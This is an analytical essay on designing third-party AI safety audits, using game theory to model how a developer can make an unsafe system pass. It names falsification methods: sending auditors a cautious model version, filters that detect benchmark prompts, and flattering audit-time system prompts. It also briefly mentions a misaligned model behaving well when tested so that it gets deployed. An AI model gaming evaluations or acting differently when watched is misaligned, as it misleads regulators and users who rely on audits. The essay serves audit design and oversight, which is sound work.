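# Designing third-party AI audits when developers can make unsafe systems pass

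## How an audit becomes a game between a certifier and a developer

In a third-party AI audit, an outside organisation assesses an AI system or the company that builds it. Regulators, customers, insurers and the public rely on the result because they cannot examine the system themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices, by a third party with deep access to non-public information.

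Third-party AI auditing is still new. In September 2026, executives of six large technology companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI has since named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the outside organisations that will examine its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

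An audit is vulnerable because the company wants a particular result and controls what the auditor examines. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and think the top two are not yet feasible. Anyone who relies on an AI audit today therefore has to allow for some chance that the developer arranged the result.

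In *Test Design under Falsification*, the economists Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study which test works best when the party being tested can spend resources to manipulate it. Their examples are car emissions tests, bank stress tests and teachers who teach to the test. The mathematics carries over to AI if we measure safety on a single scale, but that is a significant simplification, since a system may be safe on biology but unsafe on hacking.

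### The parties and the order of moves

The *certifier* designs the test and announces it. METR, a standards body or a government institute could play this part. The basic theory assumes that the certifier serves only the people who rely on the result. The *developer* owns the system and wants approval whether or not the system is safe. The *user* sees the result and approves or rejects the system. The user may be a regulator, a hospital choosing a chatbot, or the public at large, and wants to approve safe systems and reject unsafe ones.

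They move in this order:

1. The certifier announces the test, and everyone can see what it is.
2. The developer decides whether to falsify, and how much.
3. The system goes through the test, and everyone sees the result.
4. The user works out what the result means and approves or rejects.

The same body can be both certifier and user. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, oversees emissions testing and decides which cars conform. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that, when the user cannot see the falsification, a certifier who also dictates the approval decision does no better than one who only sets the test and leaves approval to a user with the same goals.

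The strategic player here is the developer. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a different game, in which the strategic player is the AI. An evaluator tests one copy of a possibly misaligned model and, if that copy behaves well, deploys another. A good test in that game is one the model cannot tell apart from deployment. Such a test does much less against a developer, which usually knows which version of its system the auditor will receive and when.

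### The terms

The *state* is the system's true safety level, which the certifier is trying to find out. In the simplest version of the theory, the state is either safe or unsafe. For a chatbot, "safe" might mean that it refuses to explain bomb-making to customers as well as to examiners.

A *test* is a published rule that gives each state a probability of producing each *grade*. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry body MLCommons, is a working example. It sends a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, has specialised language models judge whether each response violates the standard, and converts the judgements into one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). The rule involves probabilities because the judges make mistakes and a different draw of prompts would give a slightly different tally. In a perfectly accurate test, every safe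 system passes and every unsafe one fails, so those probabilities are all 0 or 1. The rule can be published without the questions, and AILuminate has hidden prompts as well as practice ones.

The *prior* is the user's estimate, before any test, of the chance that a system is safe. A hospital, for example, might estimate that about three in ten products of this kind are fit for patients. The user's *updated belief* is her estimate after she sees the grade. By Bayes' rule, it equals the share of safe systems among all those that would get that grade. This share depends on how many unsafe systems get the grade by cheating, so she has to estimate that too.

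*Falsification* means making the test show a state other than the true one, at a cost, without changing the system itself. An AI developer could send the auditor a specially cautious version of its model, or install a filter that switches on when incoming prompts resemble the benchmark's. Volkswagen's "defeat devices" worked like that filter, cutting a car's emissions only under test conditions. Retraining the model to refuse dangerous requests everywhere is not falsification, because it changes the true state. The *falsification level* is the share of unsafe systems that the developer presents to the test as safe. For a developer with a single system, it is the probability that the developer cheats if the system turns out to be unsafe.

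Falsification is *detected* if the user learns the developer's falsification strategy before she decides, and *hidden* if she doesn't. Even when falsification is hidden, the theory assumes that she understands the developer's incentives and, in equilibrium, guesses the falsification level correctly. But she cannot react if a particular developer departs from that level.

The *cost* of falsification includes expected fines, the price of the technology, damage to reputation and the psychological discomfort of lying, according to the working-paper version of *Test Design under Falsification* (Skreta and Perez-Richet, 2021). We can express this cost as a share of what approval is worth. Suppose approval would bring a developer $10 million, building the special version for the auditor takes $2 million, and there is a 10% chance of a $30 million penalty. The expected cost is $5 million, or 0.5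 of the value of approval.

*Commitment* is the certifier's ability to announce a test or a decision rule and then stick to it. Suppose an auditor promises its top grade to any chatbot with fewer than one violating response in a thousand. It has commitment if it keeps that threshold after the systems arrive, even when it would prefer to change it. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an examiner without this ability, who picks a new test at every moment. Current AI auditors do not clearly have this ability either. Brundage and colleagues describe audits run under bespoke contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see and which let developers influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings. In the basic theory, the user makes no promises. She sees the grade and then does whatever is best for her.

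### An accurate test when nobody cheats

Suppose that 30% of systems are safe. Approving a safe system is worth 1 to the user, approving an unsafe one is worth −1, and rejecting either is worth 0. Approval is worth 1 to the developer whether or not the system is safe.

Without a test, approving every system would give the user 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 per system, so she rejects them all and gets 0. With a perfectly accurate test and an honest developer, she approves the 30% of systems that pass and gets 0.30 per system. No test can do better, because she already approves every safe system and no unsafe one. The developer also gets 0.30 per system, up from 0 without the test.

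### Falsification that is free and hidden

If a developer can falsify how its system looks to the test, at no cost and without the user seeing, then safe and unsafe systems have the same chance of approval, however accurate the test is and however many grades it has. The test and the user's response to each grade determine the chance of approval for a system that looks safe and for one that looks unsafe. If looking safe gives the better chance, every developer with an unsafe system will make it look safe, and if looking unsafe somehow gave the better chance, every developer with a safe system would make it look unsafe.

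If that chance is *r*, the user's payoff is 0.3*r* − 0.7*r* = −0.4*r*. She can always get 0 by rejecting everything, so *r* must be 0 and she learns nothing from the test. Perez-Richet and Skreta write in slides for *Test Design under Falsification* that when cheating is free and unobservable, any test that favours good items ends up "fully falsified".

When falsification is free and hidden, the test adds nothing to what the user already believed, and this holds for other numbers too. If 60% of systems were safe, for example, she would approve every system without a test, for an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and she would do the same with the test.

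The developer also loses, getting 0 instead of the 0.30 that an honest, accurate test would have brought it. The loss falls entirely on safe systems, because the user can no longer tell them from unsafe ones. So developers with safe systems have a selfish reason to want cheating to be hard. In this theory, practical safeguards such as secret prompts or access to a model's internals help the user by making falsification harder to carry out or easier to detect, and a longer or cleverer questionnaire that does neither doesn't help her.

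### Falsification at half the value of approval

Free falsification is an extreme case, and a moderate cost might repair most of the damage. In the next example, the developer bears a cost of 0.5 for each unsafe system it presents as safe. Falsification is still hidden, and the test is again perfectly accurate.

The user rejects every system that fails, because only unsafe systems fail. In equilibrium, she can neither always approve nor always reject the systems that pass. If she always approved them, the developer would give up 0.5 to gain 1 on every unsafe system, all systems would pass, and she would do better to reject them because 70% would be unsafe. If she always rejected them, the developer would have no reason to falsify results, only safe systems would pass, and she would want to approve them. Both sides therefore mix, and two indifference conditions determine the equilibrium.

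The user is willing to approve some passes and reject others only if a pass is worth exactly 0 to her. Let *f* be the falsification level. Of all systems, 0.3 pass because they are safe and 0.7*f* pass because the developer falsified them, so

0.3 − 0.7*f* = 0, which gives *f* = 3/7.

At that level, her updated belief after a pass is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3), or one half, which makes her indifferent when the stakes on the two sides are equal.

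The developer is willing to falsify some unsafe systems and leave others alone only if falsifying brings exactly 0. Let *q* be the share of passes that the user approves. Falsifying gains *q* and costs 0.5, so

*q* − 0.5 = 0, which gives *q* = 1/2.

Out of 100 systems, 30 are safe and pass. The developer falsifies 30 of the 70 unsafe ones, and these pass too. The user approves half of the 60 systems that pass, on average 15 safe and 15 unsafe. She gains 15 from the safe ones and loses 15 from the unsafe ones, for a net of 0. The developer gets 30 approvals, as many as under the honest test, but falsification lowers its payoff by 15.

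| Perfectly accurate test | User's payoff per system | Developer's payoff per system |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody falsifies | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hidden falsification, free | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden falsification, cost 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |

A user who approves at random makes sense in the model even if no real person decides that way. According to the slides, the decision often lies with several third parties who do not coordinate. If half the buyers in a market trust the certificate and half ignore it, the developer faces the same odds as with a single user who approves half the time. In 2021, Skreta and Perez-Richet ruled out random approval by requiring the user to approve whenever she is indifferent. Under that rule, they found that the accurate test has no equilibrium once hidden falsification has a positive cost below 1. The 2022 version allows her to randomise.

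The user's payoff stays the same as the cost of cheating rises from just above 0 to just below 1. At a cost of 0.9, the developer still falsifies 3/7 of unsafe systems, because that fraction depends only on the user's stakes. The only change is that the user now approves nine passes in ten, but each pass is still worth 0 to her, and so is the test. A regulator who doubled the expected fine from 0.4 to 0.8 would therefore not help the user if the test stayed the same. Her payoff jumps to 0.30 only when the cost exceeds 1, because the developer then never gains from cheating.

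Higher stakes do not make the test useful either. Suppose the user loses 10 by approving an unsafe system, which is closer to how people talk about dangerous AI. The condition becomes 0.3 − 7*f* = 0, and the developer falsifies only 3 of the 70 unsafe systems. The user then approves on average 15 safe systems and 1.5 unsafe ones, for a gain of 15 and a loss of 15. A low rate of cheating is therefore weak evidence that an audit is working, because even a small amount can cancel the test's entire benefit.

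Maximising accuracy on honest inputs is therefore the wrong goal. The accurate test is the best possible one when nobody cheats, but when falsification is hidden and its cost is below 1, that test is worth no more than having no test, because it rewards the developer too much for looking safe. Skreta and Perez-Richet show that, at a cost between 0 and 1, the user does strictly better with a test that deliberately fails some safe systems, because the developer then gains nothing by falsifying.

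### What theory, experiments and cases can establish

Results like these assume that the developer wants approval, knows the test and weighs costs against gains. They can show that a design fails even under those generous assumptions, but they cannot establish what falsification costs an actual AI company. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026), a theoretical study of safety audits that online platforms try to game, contains proofs that hold for every admissible strategy, but it cautions that its synthetic results do not establish whether real platforms would accept the cost of gaming.

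Experiments can supply part of what is missing. A researcher who builds the deception knows the true state, and so can measure how often a given test misses it. It is less clear how well such a measurement applies outside the experiment. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" outside the settings of the test. An experiment in which the researcher orders the cheating also cannot show how often developers would choose to cheat. Observed cases show that real organisations have paid to pass a test, and sometimes what it cost them, but they include only the cheats that were caught, so they give only a lower bound on how often falsification happens.

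## The best test when falsification stays hidden

With 30% of systems safe and a falsification cost of 0.5, the accurate test was worth nothing to the user, because a pass was valuable enough for developers with unsafe systems to falsify. The certifier can respond by making a pass harder to get. Suppose it announces that it will fail every system that looks unsafe and pass each system that looks safe with probability one half. Falsification then gives a developer a half chance of approval, which is worth 0.5. This equals the falsification cost, so the developer gains nothing from it.

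On average, 15 of every 100 systems then pass, all of them safe. The other 15 safe systems and all 70 unsafe ones fail. The user approves every system that passes and rejects every one that fails, because only 15 of the 85 failed systems, or about 18%, are safe. The user and the developer each get a payoff of 0.15 per system. The developer got the same under the accurate test, so nobody loses from the change. If relying on an exact tie between cheating and honesty seems fragile, the certifier can pass 49% of the safe-looking systems instead, and the user still gets 0.147.

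Failing safe systems at random is less wasteful than it looks, because a system that looked safe had the same one-in-two chance of approval under the accurate test. There the user did the randomising, and she had a reason to do so only if developers actually cheated. A certifier that builds the uncertainty into the test gets the same deterrent without the cheating. It must commit to failing 15 systems that it has just measured as safe. It must also refuse second attempts, because with two draws a safe-looking system would pass with probability 0.75, and a developer that could use the same falsified version twice would cheat again.

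No other test does better in this example. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that, with two states, the certifier needs to consider only tests that nobody has a reason to falsify. If developers would falsify half of the unsafe systems under some test, the certifier can write a new test that gives half of the unsafe systems the grade of a safe one. The user gets the same information and developers save the cost of cheating. So let *a* be the pass probability of a safe system and *b* that of an unsafe one. The certifier maximises

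0.3*a* − 0.7*b*, subject to *a* − *b* ≤ *c*,

where *c* is the cost of falsification. Raising *b* by 0.01 allows the certifier to raise *a* by 0.01, which gains the user 0.003 and loses her 0.007. The best choice is therefore *b* = 0 and *a* = *c*, and her payoff is 0.3*c*.

A regulator can now help the user by raising the expected fine, *c*, provided the certifier raises the pass rate with it. Doubling *c* from 0.4 to 0.8 then doubles the user's payoff, 0.3*c*, from 0.12 to 0.24. Her payoff stays the same even if she loses 10 instead of 1 by approving an unsafe system, because no unsafe system passes.

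The certifier has to know *c*, and overestimating it is much worse than underestimating it. Suppose the certifier believes that falsification costs 0.5 and passes half of the safe-looking systems, but the true cost is 0.4. Cheating becomes worthwhile again, and the user's payoff falls back to 0. If the certifier instead believes the cost is 0.4 when it is 0.5, the user gets 0.12, a fifth less than she could have had. A certifier that is unsure of the cost should therefore set the pass rate below the one its best guess implies.

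### A scale of safety and a higher bar

With only two states, the certifier cannot raise or lower the standard. Theorem 1, the main result of Perez-Richet and Skreta (*Econometrica*, 2022), covers a whole scale of safety levels. A system's state *s* is now what the user gains by approving it. Systems at 0 or above are safe enough for her and she wants to reject the rest, so 0 is the baseline standard.

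In the worked example, states are spread evenly from −3 to 2. The user would like to approve 40% of systems, but the average state is −0.5, so without a test she rejects them all. Making a system look *d* points better than it is costs the developer γ*d*/(1 + *d*), where γ (gamma) scales the cost. Each extra point costs less than the one before. At γ = 2, making a system look 1 point better costs 1, the full value of approval, and making it look 3 points better costs 1.5.

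The certifier still needs only two grades. The user can only approve or reject, and while falsification stays hidden she cannot react to it, so Perez-Richet and Skreta can merge all grades that lead to approval into "pass" and the rest into "fail" without changing anyone's behaviour. (Extra grades become useful when she can detect falsification.)

The best test has an operational standard and a top approval probability *p*, and it works like this:

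- A system at or above the operational standard passes with probability *p*.
- A system below it passes with probability *p* minus the cost of falsifying it up to the standard, or never, if that difference is negative.

For example, suppose *p* = 1 and a developer would have to spend 0.7 on falsification for its system to reach the standard. Without falsification, the system passes with probability 0.3. The developer's expected payoff is 0.3 either way, because falsifying guarantees approval but costs 0.7. The theorem assumes that developers break such ties in the user's favor, so those with safe systems falsify up to the standard and those with unsafe systems stay honest. Every safe system then passes with probability *p*, while an unsafe one passes only with the lower probability it has without falsification.

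Relying on ties seems fragile, but the certifier can break the tie for safe systems that fall short of the standard by lowering their honest pass rate, even to zero. Their developers will then strictly prefer to falsify. The certifier cannot do this for unsafe systems, because a lower honest pass rate would lead their developers to falsify too.

The test in Theorem 1 is the best available because no other test can do better on either unsafe or safe systems. Under any other test, an unsafe system can always use falsification to reach the highest pass probability. Its chance of approval must therefore be at least that probability minus the cost of falsification, and the test in Theorem 1 gives it exactly this minimum. No safe system could pass the other test with more than that highest probability, and under Theorem 1 every safe system passes with that probability.

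The certifier still has to choose the standard and *p*. It sets the standard at the highest state that a system at the baseline can reach at a cost of no more than 1. Raising the standard makes it harder for unsafe systems to reach, but beyond that point some developers of safe systems would give up too. To choose *p*, the certifier finds the break-even state, where the user would on average gain nothing by approving every system above it. In the example this is −2, because the states from −2 to 2 average 0. If the user would reject everything without a test, *p* equals the cost of lifting a system from the break-even state to the top of the scale, or 1 if that cost is higher.

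### What falsification has to cost

The theorem rests on two assumptions about the cost of falsification. One is that making a baseline system look like the best on the scale costs at least as much as making it look like the worst, or at least as much as approval is worth. Otherwise the certifier might do better with a perverse test that rewards systems for looking unsafe, because looking unsafe would be harder to fake.

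An AI developer could easily violate this assumption. A cheap wrapper that refuses every doubtful request makes almost any chatbot look very safe, whereas a company that made its own model look dangerous would risk its reputation. The violation is probably harmless, because Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) prove in *Supplement to Test Design under Falsification* that the same test remains the best without this assumption if developers can only falsify upwards. In an ordinary safety audit, developers benefit only from falsifying in that direction.

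The other assumption, which matters more, is that one big lie must cost no more than the same lie told in two steps. For example, falsifying from −1 to 2 must not cost more than falsifying from −1 to 0 and then from 0 to 2. In effect, falsification has economies of scale. The cost γ*d*/(1 + *d*) has this property. The cost of a filter that recognises the auditor's prompts and sends them to a more cautious model probably has it too, since most of the expense is in building the filter, and a bigger lie then costs little extra.

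*Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2026) gives one example that fits the assumption and one that breaks it. Emissions-cheating software costs little to deploy after the initial investment, but memorising ever harder test problems takes more and more effort. Penalties can also break the assumption. If both the chance of detection and the fine grow with the size of the lie, doubling the lie more than doubles the expected penalty.

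Suppose a lift of 1 point costs 0.1 and a lift of 2 points costs 0.4. The rule in Theorem 1 would pass a system 1 point below the standard with probability *p* − 0.1 and a system 2 points below it with probability *p* − 0.4. The developer of the second system could then fake a single point, raising its chance of passing by 0.3 at a cost of 0.1, so the rule would no longer deter falsification. Costs like these seem plausible for AI, where small cosmetic changes, such as choosing the most flattering system prompt for the audit, cost next to nothing. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that if the cost grows with the square of the distance, which makes very small lifts cost almost nothing, the best test among those that nobody wants to falsify gives the user no information.

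### The example at three cost levels

The table applies the theorem to states spread evenly from −3 to 2. The last column shows what the user would get from an accurate pass/fail test with its bar at 0, once developers respond to it.

| γ | Operational standard | Approval chance, safe system | Approval chance, system at −1 | User's payoff, best test | User's payoff, accurate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
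| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.393 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.306 | 0 |

At γ = 2, the user gets her ideal outcome, in which she approves every safe system and no unsafe one. With the bar at 0, every developer with a system between −1 and 0 would have spent up to 1 to clear it, and a fifth of all systems would have passed by deception. With the bar at 1, developers of unsafe systems would have to spend more than 1 to clear it, so they don't try. Developers of safe systems between 0 and 1 now falsify instead, at a cost of up to 1 each. Raising the bar changes who falsifies but not the total spending on falsification, which is about 0.12 per system tested in both cases.

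The certifier doesn't need a lottery in this case. It can get the same outcome by passing every system that appears to be at 1 or above and failing the rest. This holds whenever γ is at least 1.5, the point at which raising a system from 0 to the top of the scale costs 1.

At γ = 1.3, even the highest possible standard, 2, does not deter all falsification. The developer of a system just below the baseline could give up 0.87 to reach it and still gain 0.13. The certifier removes this incentive by passing such systems with probability 0.13 when their developers don't falsify. This probability falls as systems get worse. For a system at −1, the developer would have to give up 1.3 × 3/4 = 0.975 to reach the standard, so the system passes with probability 0.025. Systems below about −1.33 never pass. About 1.6% of all systems are unsafe but approved, most of them only slightly below the baseline,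 and the user still gets 98% of her ideal payoff.

At γ = 1, cheating costs so little that a sure approval at the top would tempt developers of even the worst systems. A developer could lift a system from −3 to 2 at a cost of 5/6, so the certifier would have to offer that system a pass probability of 1/6 to deter cheating. The certifier therefore lowers *p* to 0.8, the cost of lifting a system from the break-even state of −2 to the top. Raising *p* slightly above 0.8 would make every system from −2 upwards a little more likely to be approved, which on average would neither help nor harm the user, but it would also let some systems below −2 pass, which would harm the user. The drawback of keeping *p* at 0.8 is that the user rejects a fifth of the safe systems.

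### Falsification that serves the user

Perez-Richet and Skreta call falsification productive when it raises the chance of approval for safe systems without raising it for unsafe ones. Suppose hospitals would accept a chatbot that gives one dangerous answer in 1,000, but the certifier requires one in 10,000. A chatbot that gives one in 2,000 is safe enough for hospitals, but its developer has to make it look safer than it is to pass the audit. The stricter bar works because making a dangerous chatbot look equally safe costs the developer more. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) describes the same result as a passing standard set above the true qualification threshold, so that even qualified applicants have to make an effort.

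When the certifier knows that safe systems will falsify up to the standard, passing them directly instead works with two states but fails with three, as a small example in the supplement shows. Half of all systems are at −3, a quarter are at 1 and a quarter are at 3, and falsification costs a fifth of the distance. Suppose the test passes only systems that appear to be at 3. Developers with systems at 1 falsify to look like a 3, at a cost of 2/5. For developers with systems at −3, the cost would be 6/5, which is more than approval is worth, so they don't try. The user therefore approves every safe system and no unsafe ones, and her payoff is 1.

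Now suppose the certifier passes systems at 1 directly. A developer with a system at −3 then only has to make it look like a 1 instead of a 3, which costs just 4/5. Developers start cheating, and in equilibrium the user's payoff falls to 0.

The certifier can use a more careful honest test that always passes systems at 3, passes systems at 1 with probability 0.8 and never passes systems at −3. Nobody then gains by cheating, and the user gets 0.95, the most that any test without falsification can give her in this example. She loses the remaining 0.05 because the test has to remove the incentive to cheat.

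This result is an exception to the revelation principle, a standard tool of economic theory that normally lets a designer consider only rules under which everyone tells the truth. Lacker and Weinberg (1989) had already found an exception in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*. They studied two people who share the risk of an uncertain income, one of whom can misreport it at a cost, and showed that the best contract may require misreporting. According to Perez-Richet and Skreta, Lacker and Weinberg worked out the best honest contracts, but nobody before 2022 had fully described an optimal rule that induces falsification.

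On the continuous scale, every test that is optimal for the user leads to some falsification. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that any other optimal test either produces essentially the same falsification as the test in Theorem 1 or leaves the developer worse off.

At γ = 1.3 and γ = 1, the standard is at the top of the scale, where almost no system belongs, so nearly every safe system that gets approved passes by falsification. The threat of a fine is part of what makes falsification expensive. A regulator using this test would therefore have to keep punishing the falsification it catches, even by developers it wants to approve, while still approving their systems. A public body would probably struggle to defend that policy for long.

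### Who pays for it

The burden falls on developers whose systems are safe but unremarkable. At γ = 2, a system at 1 or above passes without spending anything, a system at 0.5 has to spend two thirds of the value of approval, and a system exactly at the baseline has to spend all of it. The user bears none of this spending, and because the certifier in this theory serves only her, it has no reason to limit it.

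For the same reason, making falsification more expensive can help or hurt the developer. Under the best test, the developer's payoff in the example rises from 0.16 at γ = 1 to 0.20 at γ = 1.25, falls to 0.13 at γ = 1.5, then rises to 0.28 at γ = 2 and 0.37 at γ = 5. With honest developers and an accurate test, the payoff would be 0.40.

When the cost of cheating is low, raising it benefits the developer because the certifier can approve safe systems more often. Between 1.25 and 1.5, safe systems are already certain to be approved and the standard is at the top of the scale, so a higher cost makes the same climb more costly for the developer, while unsafe systems lose their consolation. Above 1.5, the certifier can lower the standard, so safe systems have less of a climb. A developer with a safe system might therefore support tougher penalties in one situation and oppose them in another without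 being any less honest.

Perez-Richet and Skreta split the total loss into the money spent on falsification and the loss from wrong decisions. At γ = 1, spending is 0.18 per system and the loss from wrong decisions is 0.15. At γ = 1.3, spending rises to 0.23 and the loss from wrong decisions falls below 0.01. So a test can give the user almost everything she could want while developers with safe systems lose more than half of what approval is worth to them.

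A certifier that cares about this can insist on a test that nobody wants to falsify. Perez-Richet and Skreta derived the best such test in the 2021 version of their paper. At γ = 2, it never passes systems below −0.5 and always passes those above 0.5, and the pass probability rises steadily in between, reaching one half at the baseline. Their formula gives these payoffs for the example:

| γ | User, best test | User, best honest test | Developer, best test | Developer, best honest test |
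|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.394 | 0.277 | 0.400 |
| 1.3 | 0.393 | 0.362 | 0.181 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.280 | 0.162 | 0.320 |

At γ = 2, the honest rule lowers the user's payoff by less than 2% and raises the developer's by 44%. In 2026, Perez-Richet and Skreta proved more generally that, when falsification has economies of scale, every applicant does at least as well under the best honest rule, whatever its true score. They also proved that the designer's loss from using an honest rule can be arbitrarily small while the applicants' gain is arbitrarily large. They gave a condition under which the honest rule is the best of all rules, and this condition holds more easily if the designer gives weight to applicants' welfare or to the harm that cheating does to others. One of their examples of such harm is a scandal over manipulated liver transplant lists in Germany, after which organ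 donation fell by 20 to 40%.

I expect most AI certifiers to be in that position. An auditor that quietly relied on cheating would teach developers how to cheat, and they would still have that skill at the next audit. But at γ = 2, the best honest test passes some systems just below the baseline, whereas the raised bar keeps out every unsafe system.

### Approving unsafe systems on purpose

Many people in safety regulation would refuse to approve a system they have measured as unsafe, whatever the expected payoff. How much such a ban lowers the expected payoff depends on what the user would do without a test.

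In the two-state case, the ban doesn't lower the certifier's payoff if she would reject everything by default, because the best test then never passes an unsafe system. The ban does lower her payoff if she would approve by default. Suppose 60% of systems are safe and falsification costs 0.5. The best test then passes every safe system and half of the unsafe ones, for a payoff of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Under a ban, she can pass only half of the safe systems and gets 0.3, which is still more than the 0.2 she would get with no test. If approving an unsafe system lowered her payoff by 10, however, she would no longer approve by default, and the best test would pass no unsafe systems even without a ban.

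On the continuous scale, the raised standard already keeps out every unsafe system when γ is 1.5 or more. Below that, a certifier that doesn't offer consolations has to lower the chance of passing. It sets the standard at 2 and passes systems there with a probability no higher than what a developer would have to spend to get a baseline system to that standard, which is 0.87 at γ = 1.3 and 0.67 at γ = 1. The user's payoff drops from 0.393 to 0.347 at γ = 1.3 and from 0.306 to 0.267 at γ = 1, a loss of about an eighth in each case. Out of 1,000 systems, ruling out consolations rejects 53 more safe ones at either value of γ, and it rejects 16 more unsafe ones at γ = 1.3 and 22 more at γ = 1. Developers lose more than the user does. At γ = 1.3, their payoff falls from 0.18 to 0.11, because reaching the standard takes as much effort as before but gives them a smaller chance of passing.

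Going back to the accurate test would be a much worse way to respect the principle. At γ = 1.3, the user would unintentionally approve 347 unsafe systems out of 1,000, compared with 16 approved deliberately.

The example also assumes that each point below the baseline hurts the user only as much as each point above it helps, which is unrealistic for a dangerous AI system. If each point below the baseline hurts her ten times as much, the break-even state rises from −2 to about −0.63, and no system below that can pass. At γ = 1, the best test then approves only about 3 unsafe systems in 1,000, and a ban lowers her payoff by 6% instead of 13%. As the harm grows further, the best test becomes the ban. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a different model, where a principal sets the statistical threshold for approval and applicants decide whether to take part. When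 false approvals are very harmful, as with drugs, the best threshold may be close to the strictest one worth considering, at which there are no false approvals.

So for high-stakes AI systems, I think the objection is right in practice, and accepting it sacrifices little. The theory considers only average payoffs on a scale with a known worst case. It leaves out the effect on trust in a certificate when the public learns that some holders failed the measurement and were certified by lottery. A certifier that adopts the ban still needs the raised bar, and if cheating is easy, it still has to reject some safe systems at random.

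## The best test when falsification can be detected

Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that, with two states, safe and unsafe, the best test under detected falsification leaves the developer indifferent between many levels of falsification and is still useful to the user. In the running example, where 30% of systems are safe, a developer facing this test expects the same payoff whether it falsifies none of its unsafe systems, a tenth of them or three sevenths. It gains nothing by falsifying more than three sevenths, because the user then rejects every system, whatever its grade.

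The best test under hidden falsification also left the developer with nothing to gain from cheating, but only by failing safe systems. It failed half of them when the cost of falsification was 0.5 and all of them when it was zero. Detection gives the certifier another deterrent, even without a fine. A user who knows how much the developer falsifies trusts each grade less, which Perez-Richet and Skreta call devaluation, and some grades are then no longer good enough for approval.

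Detection here means that the user learns the falsification level, but not which systems the developer falsified. Suppose a former employee reveals that a developer's audit filter makes two in seven of its unsafe models pass the test. A hospital considering one of the developer's models then knows this rate, but not whether the filter made this one pass. If the hospital could identify the falsified models, it would reject them, and the accurate test would work again.

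### Why two grades are not enough

Suppose that 30 of 100 systems are safe and that a pass/fail test is accurate. Falsification is free, but the user sees how much the developer falsifies before she decides whether to approve. If the developer falsifies the results of 20 of the 70 unsafe systems, 50 systems pass, of which 30 are safe. The user still gains by approving systems that pass, so the developer gets 50 approvals instead of the 30 it would get without falsification.

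The developer does better still by falsifying the results of 30 unsafe systems, or 3/7 of all the unsafe ones. Then 60 systems pass, half of them unsafe, and the user gains exactly 0 on average by approving a system that passes. The theory assumes that she approves when she is indifferent. (If she didn't, the developer would falsify only 29, and she would gain almost nothing.) The developer's payoff is 0.60 per system and the user's is 0.

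So detection alone doesn't help a user who relies on an accurate pass/fail test. It helps the developer, which got 0 when falsification was free and hidden. In that case, the user had to assume the worst because she couldn't react if the developer held back. Now the developer can show her that it has stopped at 30, and she goes along. The developer would also pick this outcome if it could design the test itself.

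A moderate cost of falsification doesn't change the user's payoff under the accurate test. At a cost of 0.5 per system, the developer still falsifies 30 systems, because each one brings it 1.

A different pass/fail test doesn't help either when falsification is free. In the 2018 working-paper version, Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that every test with two grades gives the user a payoff of 0. If a pass is good enough for approval when everyone is honest, the developer can keep falsifying until a pass is only just good enough. Falsification up to that point loses the developer no approvals, because a pass still leads to approval. For even a little falsification to lose the developer approvals, the certifier needs a grade that is only just good enough for approval before any falsification.

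### Adding a middle grade

The certifier can create such a grade by adding noise to the accurate test. In the example it uses these probabilities:

| | Top grade | Middle grade | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that looks safe | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| System that looks unsafe | 0 | 1/7 | 6/7 |

If the developer is honest, 20 safe systems get the top grade. The middle grade goes to 10 safe systems and 10 unsafe ones, so approving them is worth exactly 0 to the user, and she approves them. The other 60 unsafe systems fail. The developer gets 40 approvals. The user gains 30 from the safe systems and loses 10 from the unsafe ones, which averages 0.20 per system over all 100.

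Now let the developer falsify 21 of its 70 unsafe systems. Devaluation works as follows:

1. The 21 falsified systems get grades as if they were safe, so 14 get the top grade and 7 the middle one.
2. Of the 49 unsafe systems that the developer left alone, 7 get the middle grade and 42 fail.
3. The middle grade now has 10 safe holders and 14 unsafe ones. The user knows the falsification level, works this out and rejects the middle grade.
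4. The top grade has 20 safe holders and 14 unsafe ones. The user still approves it.
5. The developer ends up with 34 approvals, six fewer than it would have had by being honest.

If the developer falsifies even one system, the middle grade falls below 0 and the developer's approvals drop from 40 to about 21. It can recover the lost approvals only through the top grade, by falsifying 30 systems. The top grade then contains 20 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones, which brings the developer back to 40 approvals. Honesty also gets it 40, so it may as well be honest.

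The one-third in the table comes from this comparison. Let *m* be the probability that a safe system gets the middle grade, and *c* the cost of falsifying one system. For the middle grade to be worth exactly 0, an unsafe system must get it with probability 3*m*/7. Honesty then gives the developer 0.3 + 0.3*m*, and falsifying 3/7 of the unsafe systems gives it 0.6(1 − *m*) − 0.3*c*. The two are equal when

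*m* = (1 − *c*)/3.

The user's payoff is 0.3(1 − *m*), so she wants the lowest *m* that keeps the developer honest. When the cost is 0.5, *m* falls to 1/6 and her payoff rises to 0.25.

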